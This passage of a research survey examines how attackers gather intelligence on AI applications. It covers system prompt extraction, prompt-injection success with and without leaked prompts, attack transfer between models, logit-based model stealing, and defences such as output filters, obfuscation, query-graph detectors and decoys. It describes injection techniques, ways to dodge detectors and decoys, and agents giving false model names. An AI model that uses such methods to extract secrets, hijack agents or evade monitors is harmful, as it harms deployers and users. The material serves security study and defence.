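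These were real products, but all ran on one company's models, and the researchers judged that more than 95% lacked adequate protection. Applications from more careful developers may do better, but they are still vulnerable. Serpa and colleagues list an earlier attack, HouYi, which in 2023 worked on 31 of 36 commercial applications and stole system prompts from some of them.

Serpa and colleagues' own study, Nevan, covers far more models. They tested 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface. They gave each model the same system prompt, containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then wrote to the model as an ordinary user and tried to get the code. They counted a success only when the exact code appeared in a reply.

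The attacks got the code from 296 models, or 82% of the list. The share was 86% after excluding 17 models that could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. Most of these successes took little effort. Techniques prepared in advance worked on 234 models, 213 of them with a single message, and the agent, working on its own, got the code from 59 more in about five and a half hours. Most of the successful requests made the model reproduce its instructions in an altered form with the code still in them, so these requests would probably also expose the ordinary contents of a system prompt.

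The code was much harder to extract from the remaining 50 models. They included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, although the code had been extracted from slightly older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5. In the last phase, the researcher and the agent tried three families of techniques in more than 500 conversations each, and none worked. One other technique worked on one model. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to the newest models from the largest companies.

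It is also not an estimate for AI applications in general, as Serpa and colleagues say. OpenRouter's list gives an obscure role-playing model the same weight as one with millions of users. The code was synthetic and had no meaning, and a model might be more or less likely to reveal a password or a medical record. A single success counted, whether or not it could be repeated, and the human's choices affected which techniques the agent tried on the difficult models. A failure does not prove that a model is safe, since another technique might have worked.

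### How much does the system prompt help?

In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared attackers who had a target's prompt with attackers who did not. The researchers used leaked prompts from five coding agents to build simulated versions of them, each running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The attack was in the description of a malicious tool. An agent reads the descriptions of all its tools, so this kind of attack can work whatever the user asks for. One language model wrote the description, another scored how well it worked, and the first then revised it, for up to 20 rounds.

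In the first condition, the writing model had no information about the agent's prompt. In the second, it had a related prompt that anyone could find online, as if the attacker had come across an outdated version. In the third, it had the exact prompt and tool definitions. The table gives the share of 100 test cases per agent in which the agent ran the attacker's command:

| Simulated agent | No prompt | Related public prompt | Exact prompt |
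|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

On average, having a prompt more than tripled the attack's success rate, and a related prompt worked as well as the real one. A company that changes its prompt after a leak may therefore gain very little if the new version resembles the old. Nearly all of the attack's success against Cursor and Trae depended on having a prompt, but a prompt helped much less against Cline, where the attack worked most of the time without one. Small differences between the last two columns probably mean nothing, because the 100 cases for each agent combine only ten malicious commands with ten user requests each.

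The 20% average may understate what uninformed attackers can do, because Xie and colleagues designed their method around the prompt. A hand-written attack from earlier work averaged 50% on the same simulated agents, though the comparison is not clean because the people who wrote that attack had also extracted the products' prompts. On the real products, the hand-written attack succeeded in only 2% of cases, while descriptions that Xie and colleagues had refined on the simulations averaged 50%. An attacker with a leaked prompt can therefore build an imitation of a product that is good enough to practise on, without the company seeing the attempts.

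The prompt contains the agent's safety rules along with its tools, so this experiment partly measures how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. When the agent refused, the writing model looked up which rule had caused the refusal and rewrote the description to avoid triggering it.

### How much does it help to know the model?

Knowing the model's name on its own helps an attacker little. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) compared injections by attackers who knew the user's and model's names with injections by attackers who did not. Using the correct names raised the success rate by 4.1%, and wrong guesses lowered it slightly.

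Practising on the same model the target uses can matter much more. Xie and colleagues refined tool descriptions against simulated agents running Claude 4 Sonnet, then tried them on the same agents running GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one version of the attack, the success rate fell from 87% on Claude to an average of 26% on the other models. For Copilot it fell from 85% to almost nothing, but for Cline with GPT-5 it was 95%. Xie and colleagues think the Copilot attack transferred poorly because Copilot puts all its tool descriptions in one unstructured line, which different models interpret differently.

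A company that changes the model behind its application may disrupt an attack without knowing it, but it cannot count on this because some attacks work on many models.

### Preparing an attack on a different model

An attack transfers when someone prepares it on one model and it works on another. Transfer makes fingerprinting less important, because the attacker can practise on a different model without knowing which one the target is.

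Injections transfer better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way round. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that, on average, 82.5% of the tasks in which an injection hijacked GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also ended in a hijack on other models. Many injections that worked on weaker models failed on GPT-5. An attacker who does not know the target's model can therefore prepare an injection on the most robust model available and expect it to work on weaker ones.

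A public competition produced the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models without the agent's final answer revealing the hijack. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models in this repeat test, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

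Only 44 of the attacks had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Still, many attacks failed some of the time even on the model they had originally beaten, so a transfer rate of 44–81% to an unfamiliar model is high.

This seems to conflict with the sharp drop that Xie and colleagues saw when they changed the model. One likely reason is that they refined their attack against a single model over many rounds, which can produce text that depends on that model's quirks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which studied an earlier competition, found that most successful attacks were closely fitted to one model and one goal, but a significant minority worked on several models and goals with minimal changes.

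An attacker can also reuse a model trained to write attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained to write injections against one leading model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. The attack model also worked well against models that were not used in its training, including GPT-6-Luna. Even if its success rate against a new target is low at first, some successes are enough for training to continue on that target. According to the paper, this reuse is valuable because training a new attack model for each target is expensive and because an attacker may not know which model an application uses.

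### Learning from the target's replies

Feedback from the target can make up for a lack of prior knowledge. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections against seven models acting as agents on 1,024 tasks involving web content. The original, fixed injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. A program then revised each injection in response to what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 31% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 79–95% for the other five.

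Some of this gain must come from having up to 64 tries instead of one, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of feedback. The gain also depended on the attacker's goal. For Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to influence the answer, but on 8% of tasks where the attacker needed the agent to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%.

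An attacker can get this kind of feedback from the victim's own system only if that system replies to strangers. Someone who emails an injection to a company's internal assistant may never learn what the assistant did with it. But if the company uses a product that anyone can buy, the attacker can open an account and run all 64 attempts there. The victim can't see these attempts, though the product's maker could notice them.

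### When an attacker needs no reconnaissance

An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can skip most of this preparation. Even the fixed injections in *BrowseSafe++* worked on up to 4% of tasks. If the same rates held for a thousand agents reading a web page with such an injection, about five to forty would follow it. That could be enough for someone sending spam or collecting passwords, but it would be of little use to someone who wants one particular company's files.

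Some wording also works across many scenarios and models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 63 successful attacks were nearly identical versions of one template, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds such a template in a public collection has a reasonable chance of success without studying the target's model or its filters.

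However, the participants knew a lot that a real attacker would have to find out. They saw the whole conversation up to the attack and the exact action the agent had to take, including the name of the tool and the values to give it. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers outside a competition would need separate reconnaissance to learn, for example, the names of the available tools or the identifier of a particular email. The persuasive part of an injection can therefore be generic even when the instruction it contains is specific to one application.

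How much reconnaissance an attack needs depends largely on what the attacker wants the agent to do. An attacker can get an assistant to recommend a product without knowing anything about its tools, but getting it to mark a particular email as read requires knowing which tool does that and which email to name. Some powerful actions need almost no reconnaissance because every product of a certain kind supports them. Every coding agent that Xie and colleagues studied had a tool for running commands, which is partly why they chose to attack that tool.

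## Can AI systems hide what attackers want to know?

Companies can hide information about their AI systems fairly well when nobody outside needs it. If only employees use a model server, the company can take it off the public internet without any customer noticing. But a public chatbot has to answer strangers, and its answers depend on the model and the system prompt, so they always reveal some information. To hide more, the company usually has to remove a feature that honest users or developers want.

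### Publishing less and closing open servers

According to MITRE, attackers can learn from research papers, which often explain a method in enough detail to reproduce it, and from technical blogs, which are more likely to mention practical details such as the software a company uses. Many organisations train an open model design on their own data, so a post that names the design helps an attacker build a realistic copy to practise on.

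A company loses little by leaving such details out of a blog post, but it can't leave them out of a manual that its customers need or a paper that other scientists are supposed to check. It has to decide what to leave out before publishing, because it can't recall copies afterwards. If it shares models or data, hosting them on its own servers at least gives it some record of who downloaded them.

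Taking a model server off the internet, or putting it behind a login, has a clearer effect. A login blocks the requests that scanners use to get software versions and lists of models. Employees lose little, since they can sign in or connect through the company's network. But these measures help only companies that run their own model servers.

A public service can require accounts, but attackers can open them too. Accounts mainly let the provider link queries to a customer and limit how many each customer sends. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. To enforce a limit across all of them, the provider would have to pool records of every user's queries, which creates a privacy risk.

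Developers can also show users a general error message and keep the details in an internal log. This hides the names and versions of components, though it makes faults harder for customers to diagnose. It doesn't hide which requests fail, and attackers can sometimes learn a lot from that pattern alone.

### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

The simplest way to protect a system prompt is to include an instruction not to reveal it. Studies disagree about how well this works. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) found it inadequate after extracting supposedly secret prompts from Claude and Bing Chat. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found such instructions effective, but tested them only against handwritten attacks. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), an instruction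 weakened every attack tested, including automated ones, but none of the attacks had been adapted to get around it.

*Just Ask* (2026), which used a coding agent to extract prompts, tested instructions that described the kinds of attack to expect. The instructions reduced the similarity between the extracted prompt and the real one by 18.4%, which could mean the defence is either weak or fairly strong. In a different test, described below, removing the system prompt altogether lowered a similar score by only about 20%, because even unrelated answers scored quite high. The two scales may not be comparable.

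How well a secrecy instruction works probably depends largely on the model. In the test by Serpa and colleagues, an instruction to keep the code secret failed on most models but mostly worked on the newest ones from the largest companies. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out. But *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model may follow the attacker's text instead, as with any other defence inside the context.

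Developers can also search automatically for better prompt wording. *PSM* (2025) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which a program tries to make the prompt harder to extract while keeping the application working. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also suits companies that rent a model from a provider.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

An output filter compares the model's answer with the system prompt and blocks the answer if they match too closely. The filter in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* looked for any five-word sequence that appeared in both. This was not enough to prevent leaks, because a model can reveal its prompt in a translation or paraphrase that shares no such sequence with it.

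Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, compared several protections on 79 real system prompts from custom GPTs, which they ran on two small open models. They attacked each prompt in two ways. First, they sent 16 requests that earlier researchers had used to extract prompts. Then they asked ordinary questions, such as how the assistant could help, and used a program that reconstructs a prompt from the answers. The table shows how many words the attacker's result shared with the real prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

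| Protection | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 55.6 | 31.5 |
| Second model rewrites suspicious requests | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| New answer if the first is too similar to the prompt | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 |

The last row shows the lowest score to expect, since two texts usually share some words by chance. An instruction made almost no difference on this model. Comparing meanings instead of exact words did better against extraction requests, but it missed leaks in other languages because the comparison software was trained mostly on English.

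PromptKeeper came close to the minimum in both columns. It uses the probability that the model assigned to each token of its own answer. For an answer of n tokens, it calculates the average

M = (1/n) × Σ log Pr(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens).

Beforehand, the developer records typical values of M for answers the model writes with and without the system prompt. PromptKeeper then calculates how much more likely the new answer's M is among answers written with the prompt than among those written without it. If this ratio is low, the answer reveals little about the prompt, and PromptKeeper sends it to the user. If the ratio is high, PromptKeeper discards the answer and has the model write another using a dummy prompt, which has the same length and style as the real prompt but contains only general instructions.

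The developer sets the cut-off by choosing what share of leaking answers the test may pass as safe. The main experiments used 5%. A higher share lets the application follow its real instructions more closely but slightly reduces secrecy.

The defence uses a dummy prompt because an attacker can learn from a refusal. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an assistant's system prompt limited emails to 100 words. With a filter that simply blocked leaking answers, an attacker could have the model repeat guesses at the limit, and the application returned nothing only when a guess was close. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated every guess, right or wrong, so the attacker learned nothing from the pattern of responses.

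These results come from testing known attacks on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The tests did not include attacks designed to defeat PromptKeeper. The method also needs token probabilities, which companies can get from a model they run themselves but often not from one they rent. If an application builds a different system prompt for each question, PromptKeeper has to estimate typical values of M each time, which takes considerably more computation.

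### Making a stolen prompt useless

Another approach accepts that the prompt will leak and makes the leaked copy worthless. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, replace the system prompt with one that produces the same behaviour but makes no sense to a reader. Their program starts with random content s′ and repeatedly adjusts it to minimise

Σ difference(model's answer with s, model's answer with s′),

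where s is the original prompt and the sum runs over a set of typical user requests.

In one version, s′ consists of ordinary tokens. The other version works better and uses the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before processing them. These lists need not correspond to any word, so the model has no readable text to repeat.

Pape and colleagues report that the obfuscated prompts worked about as well as the originals on eight measures of similarity between answers. They then tried to recover the original prompts in three ways. An attacker who could only send queries generally failed. One of two attackers with full access to the model and the obfuscated prompt also generally failed, and the other recovered individual words but no meaningful text.

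The defence mostly requires a single round of computing for each prompt, though a developer who edits the original prompt presumably has to repeat it. The stronger version also requires access to the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers, which usually means an open model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists two related methods, ProxyPrompt and SysVec. ProxyPrompt replaces the prompt with an optimised stand-in. SysVec moves the instructions into the model's internal activity, so it also requires access to the model.

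Obfuscation protects the wording of a prompt, which matters most to a company that considers it valuable property. It protects less against someone preparing an injection, because the obfuscated prompt has to preserve the application's behaviour. An attacker can still test which tools an agent uses and which requests it refuses.

### Disguising which model is in use

Ordinary differences between applications do little to hide a model from LLMmap. Query limits would not help much either, because LLMmap asks only eight questions and many customers send more than that in one sitting. Retraining a model just to disguise it is expensive.

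Effectively hiding a model's identity would also cause problems for customers. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in mid-2024. At 11 of the 31 endpoints tested, the answers followed a different pattern from those of the models Meta had released. Customers can notice such differences only if a model's answers reveal something about which model wrote them.

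### A leak that providers closed in 2024

OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the size and architecture of their leading models, but Carlini and colleagues showed that people could recover some of this information through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to access the models.

The method depends on how a language model chooses its next token. The model's internal state is a list of h numbers. To get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary, the model multiplies this list by a matrix W, its last layer:

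scores = W × internal state.

The vocabulary is much larger than the internal state. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, l was 32,000 while h was between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of at most h basic patterns. Anyone who collects more than h lists can calculate how many independent patterns they contain, which gives h, the model's width. The same calculation gives W, up to an unknown linear transformation.

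The APIs did not return complete lists of scores, but Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct them by combining two features. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the method on five of its models. They found the widths of three older models for one or two dollars each, and those of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The researchers also recovered the whole last layer of two older models for $4 and $12. They estimated that recovering it for the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions would cost up to $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try.

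Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer, because it is only a small part of a model and they knew of no way to extend the method to the other layers. The result mattered because it showed that anyone could get exact internal details of a commercial model through normal use.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. All the possible changes had drawbacks. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, but developers used it for legitimate purposes, such as restricting answers to a fixed format. Banning queries that used both logit bias and probabilities would have preserved more functions but made the attack only about ten times more expensive. Without probabilities, the most efficient version of the attack needed 3.7 queries for each score,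 compared with 0.25 for the best version that used them.

The restrictions seem to have blocked this attack. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, report that major models no longer accept the queries it relied on. However, commonly used APIs still return some probabilities, typically for at most 20 tokens, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026).

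Boyle and colleagues keep the scores but protect them with noise calculated from the model's internal state and a secret key. The same question always gets the same noise, so an attacker cannot remove it by repeating the question and averaging the answers. When the noise was random and fresh for each answer, averaging removed it after about 40 repetitions in their tests. The full method, which includes a step that helps preserve the ranking of the tokens, resisted every attack they tried, and the quality of the answers remained high.

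Attackers can still learn from response times when other channels are closed. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit from the second half of 2024 that measured how quickly 17 API providers responded. Eight responded faster by reusing earlier work when a new request began the same way as an old one, and seven of those shared the saved work between customers. The auditors inferred part of the architecture of an OpenAI model from timing alone. Researchers have used the same kind of signal to reconstruct other users' prompts on some open-source serving software. Storing each customer's saved work separately prevents this but gives up much of the gain in speed.

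Providers have since started to hide the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. But in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### What nobody can hide

Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone with a copy can study it indefinitely. A business that builds on an open model can decline to say which one it uses, but it can't stop attackers from examining the model. Attackers can also study open-source applications. *Just Ask* could check the prompts it extracted from two coding tools, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, because the real prompts were in the public code.

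Attackers can also learn about a system from behaviour that every user can observe. In the PromptKeeper test, testers recovered part of an unprotected prompt by asking ordinary questions, without requesting to see it. Jiang and colleagues note that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model, which would defeat its purpose.

A defender also cannot interfere with preparation on the attacker's own computer, such as practising on a simulated agent or on a private copy of the target's model. MITRE calls such offline work "difficult to mitigate".

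### Is secrecy worth the trouble?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for software developers, lists system prompt leakage among its ten main risks for language-model applications. According to OWASP guidance quoted by Serpa and colleagues, a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and developers should never use it as a security control or put passwords, access keys or database credentials in it.

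This advice follows a principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A key is short, and its owner can replace it after a leak. A system prompt makes a poor key because the model needs it for every answer, and replacing it may not help, since a related prompt can be as useful to an attacker as the exact one. The noise that Boyle and colleagues add to a model's scores fits the principle much better, because they published the method and only the key has to stay secret.

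The usual reply is that secrecy can still make attacks harder, as long as the system's security doesn't depend on it. Xie and colleagues' experiment supports this, since their attack succeeded far more often with a prompt than without one. The restrictions on API outputs also raised the cost of an attack that had been very cheap.

But only one attacker may have to do the extra work. Once somebody has extracted a popular product's prompt and posted it online, everyone else can read it. Secrecy is likely to last longer for a small company's internal assistant, which few people can query and fewer would bother to write about. Even then, secrecy may not stop an attack, since the same attack usually worked on the simulated version of Cline without any prompt.

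Kerckhoffs's principle is also hard to apply to the model itself. It assumes that engineers can build something that stays safe when everyone knows the design. David C doubts that anyone can do this for a language model's handling of instructions, though engineers can do it for the software around the model. The prompts that *Just Ask* extracted from commercial products contained rules against jailbreaks and descriptions of what the content filters covered, which could help an attacker get around them. If a shop's prompt limits refunds to £50, a customer who reads it may try to talk the model into paying more, but this won't work if the payment software enforces the limit. Serpa and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing critical rules with fixed checks outside the model.

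Secrecy can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Providers return hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and some developers had posted session records online without being able to read those parts. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 such passages from public collections and found 182 credentials, including passwords and access keys.

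## Can defenders notice probing, or mislead whoever is doing it?

Defenders can record every message sent to a live system, but they still have to work out which are hostile. A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant about its guidelines may want to know the returns policy, and one who then asks for the exact wording may want to quote it in a complaint. Someone who asks for that wording in thirty different ways is more likely to want the system prompt, but a filter that judges each message separately can't detect the pattern.

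### Judging a series of messages

Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard to catch people who try to extract a system prompt over many messages. It sits in front of the application and checks each message before the model receives it. It doesn't need the system prompt, the model's answers or access to the model's internals, so a company can use it with a model it rents from another provider.

AdvGuard first uses a small language model, retrained on examples of prompt extraction, to give each message a risk score between 0 and 1. It blocks messages that score above 0.8, which stops blunt requests such as an order to print the system prompt.

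Messages that pass this check go into a graph, a network of points and links. AdvGuard converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the most similar earlier message in the same session. If the similarity is above a threshold, it links the two. The threshold comes from a sample of 10,000 harmless messages and is set high enough that unrelated questions usually stay unlinked. Repeated attempts at the same thing form a growing group, and each group C gets the score

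s(C) = Σ similarity(i, j),

where the sum runs over the linked pairs of messages in the group. A group scores highly if it is large and its messages closely resemble each other.

AdvGuard then applies Grubbs' test, a standard way to find outliers. The test subtracts the average score from the highest group score and divides by the standard deviation. A large result means that one group stands out. Nayan and colleagues also tried a fixed cut-off, which wrongly flagged 30–69% of harmless messages in three collections of conversations, compared with at most 6.7% for Grubbs' test.

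Even an unusually high score doesn't prove hostile intent, since someone who revises a cover letter many times also produces a large group of similar messages. The last step is therefore a graph neural network, a model that learns from the pattern of links as well as their strength. Two groups with the same total score might have different patterns, such as a chain in which each message varies the one before it, or a cluster of variations on a single original. Neither pattern is suspicious in itself, but the network has learned from labelled examples which patterns tend to go with extraction. If it classifies a group as hostile, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

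Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on queries from four attack methods, mixed with five collections of harmless queries at a ratio of one to nine. It caught 91.14–100% of the hostile queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones, and less than 1% in 16 of the 20 combinations. The four exceptions all involved a collection of school maths problems, perhaps because these resemble each other. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attack in which a specially trained model writes the queries, while PromptGuard and LLM Guard, two filters that judge each message separately, caught about 35% and 71%.

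The graph accounts for much of this advantage. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the risk score alone caught 69% of hostile queries and flagged 18.3% of harmless ones. The complete system caught every hostile query and flagged 3.2% of harmless ones.

In another test, LeakAgent and a second attack program, PLeak, could revise their queries based on the replies. Without a defence, they recovered the exact system prompt from four open models 73–95% of the time. AdvGuard reduced this to at most 1%, as did PromptKeeper.

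These programs reacted to refusals, but nobody had redesigned them to avoid AdvGuard's graph. An attacker who knew about the graph could vary the wording and subject of each message so that it linked fewer of them. Nayan and colleagues expect that this would take many more queries and make it harder to piece the prompt together, which is plausible but untested.

A more basic limitation is that the outlier test and the neural network only start once a group contains 30 messages. Many attackers need far fewer. Serpa and colleagues often needed only one, and LLMmap uses eight questions on varied subjects. Only the risk score can stop attacks this short. It may do so fairly often when the request is blunt, since with the graph switched off it caught 95.0–99.7% of extraction requests from five other collections. But it was trained on prompt extraction, so there is little reason to expect it to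 flag LLMmap's questions.

AdvGuard also examines only what users type, so it misses instructions that reach the model through a retrieved document or a tool's output. Those instructions require different filters.

### How many of the alarms are real?

If attacks are rare enough, a detector with a false positive rate of 3.4% will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 queries are hostile and the detector catches all of them. It also flags 3.4% of the other 99,900, or about 3,400 harmless queries, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are real.

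In general, if p is the share of queries that are hostile, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The following table assumes that the detector catches every hostile query:

| Hostile queries per 100,000 | False alarms at a 3.4% rate | Real share of alarms at 3.4% | Real share of alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
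| 10,000 | 3,060 | 77% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3,366 | 23% | 91% |
| 100 | 3,397 | 2.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 3,400 | 0.3% | 9% |

The first row has the same mix as the AdvGuard tests, in which one query in ten was hostile. Few real applications are likely to face anything close to that. But 3.4% was among AdvGuard's worst results, and its alarms would be far more useful at the rates it achieved on some other collections.

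The rate is per query, so users may notice the errors more than it suggests. If false alarms occurred independently at 3.4% per query, 29% of ten-message sessions would contain at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in sessions where someone keeps rephrasing the same request. When the graph raises a false alarm, the user loses the rest of the session, and Nayan and colleagues do not report how many honest sessions would end this way. The 30-message minimum should protect most people, since the average WildChat conversation has about 12 turns.

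A company's response to an alarm should therefore depend on how reliable the alarm is. Keeping more detailed logs of a suspicious session does little harm to honest users even if most alarms are false, but closing their accounts on the same evidence would be hard to justify.

### Probing from many accounts

AdvGuard keeps a separate graph for each session and explicitly leaves attackers who cooperate across accounts out of scope. An attacker could open eight accounts and send one of LLMmap's questions from each, and every account would look like it belonged to a customer who tried the product once and left.

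Combining everyone's messages into a single graph would not be a simple solution. Thousands of honest customers ask a bank's assistant how to replace a lost card, and their questions would form a larger group than most attacks. Combining messages would also raise the same privacy problem as enforcing query limits across accounts. Nayan and colleagues leave linking sessions and combining data privately to future work.

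Rate limits, which cap how many messages an account can send in a given time, work best against attackers who need a lot of output, but such attackers can spread their work across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a less capable model on the output of a stronger one. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges.

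A later campaign was larger but used fewer accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A daily limit low enough to interfere with this could also affect honest customers whose agents may call the model hundreds of times a day.

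These campaigns were meant to copy a model's abilities, not to prepare a prompt injection, and Anthropic made the attributions itself. They still show that a well-funded organisation can obtain thousands of accounts despite a provider's terms of service and regional restrictions, and that a provider can notice coordinated use when there is enough of it.

Someone preparing an injection needs to probe much less. The program in *BrowseSafe++* made up to 64 attempts per task, which an attacker could spread over 64 accounts. Limits of hundreds of messages a day would have no effect on that attacker. Stricter identity checks would help more, because each extra account would need another phone number, payment card or identity document. But honest customers would have to go through the same checks, and criminals can buy or borrow other people's details.

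### Decoys and planted secrets

A decoy largely avoids the problem of finding rare attacks among many honest queries. A company can set up a server that looks like a badly protected language model but that no employee or customer uses. Anyone who contacts it is worth investigating but may not be hostile, since security researchers and search companies also scan the internet.

Decoys of this kind have recorded mass scanning for exposed model servers. Defenders can use them to learn which addresses are scanning and what the scanners look for. They are of limited use against someone studying a single company's chatbot, because that person has no reason to visit an unrelated server. To detect that person, the decoy has to be somewhere they would look.

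On a smaller scale, a developer could plant a canary token, such as a fake password in a system prompt. The application never uses the password, so anyone who tries to log in with it has probably read the prompt. The token takes almost no effort to set up, and honest users will rarely trigger it. An attacker who suspects a trap can avoid using the password and still learn from the rest of the prompt.

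The developer can also search the model's answers for the token before users see them. This filter would have stopped every success Serpa and colleagues counted, since each one required the exact secret code to appear in an answer. But an attacker who expected the filter could ask for the prompt in a form that disguised the token. An alarm on the password's use is harder to avoid in this way, because a password only works if someone enters it exactly.

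Some decoys target AI agents that carry out attacks themselves. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that responds to the agent's actions with false information consistent with the real application. In tests with eight agents built for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the real target from 95.8% to 79.2%, a larger reduction than fixed decoys achieved. In 18.8% of runs, the decoy also got the agent to reveal the attacker's API key, a credential for using a paid service.

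Attackers can learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Rouxii, an AI agent for penetration testing, correctly identified open-source decoys 19% of the time without help and 97% of the time when its instructions listed specific signs to look for. Widely used decoys are therefore likely to lose their value unless defenders keep changing them.

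### Finding out which model is attacking

Pasquini and colleagues, two of whom also created LLMmap, wanted to identify the model behind an attacking agent. LLMmap can't do this because a defender can't question the attacker's model and sees only what the agent does on the defender's own systems.

Shibboleth is a set of decoy services that demand information in return for something an AI agent wants. One offers fake credentials for an electricity company's substations. To connect, the agent must state which model it is running on. To get the credentials, it must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse the change, as an employee might have to.

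Agents often give false names at first, usually those of retired models. The decoy rejects common false names and asks again. Shibboleth accepts the first valid name that is not on its list of known false ones. If the agent never gives one, Shibboleth compares the agent's writing with samples from known models, using sequences of two to five characters.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this with 15 models on attack tasks such as finding passwords or gaining access unnoticed. On the two decoys that collected writing, Shibboleth identified the right model in 90–92% of runs, even when its samples came only from other tasks or other agent software. Most of this success came from the stated names. Writing style alone was enough in 36–54% of runs, much better than the 7% expected from guessing but too unreliable to use on its own.

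Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and passes it their results. Harnesses differ in how long they wait for a slow command, whether they run several commands at once, and whether they hide passwords from the model. The decoy therefore leaks three credentials in different formats and records which one the agent uses, then delays a response for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out. It identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

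Pasquini and colleagues also tested attackers who expected to be asked for a name. They told agents running on six of the models to give a particular false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77% in this test, which used one type of task. The researchers then changed Shibboleth to trust a name only if it has writing samples from the named model, which raised overall accuracy against lying agents to 79%.

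However, the improvement depended on the choice of false names. All three belonged to models for which Shibboleth had no samples. An attacker who told the agent to give the name of a popular model might still get past Shibboleth, because it would probably have samples from that model and accept the name.

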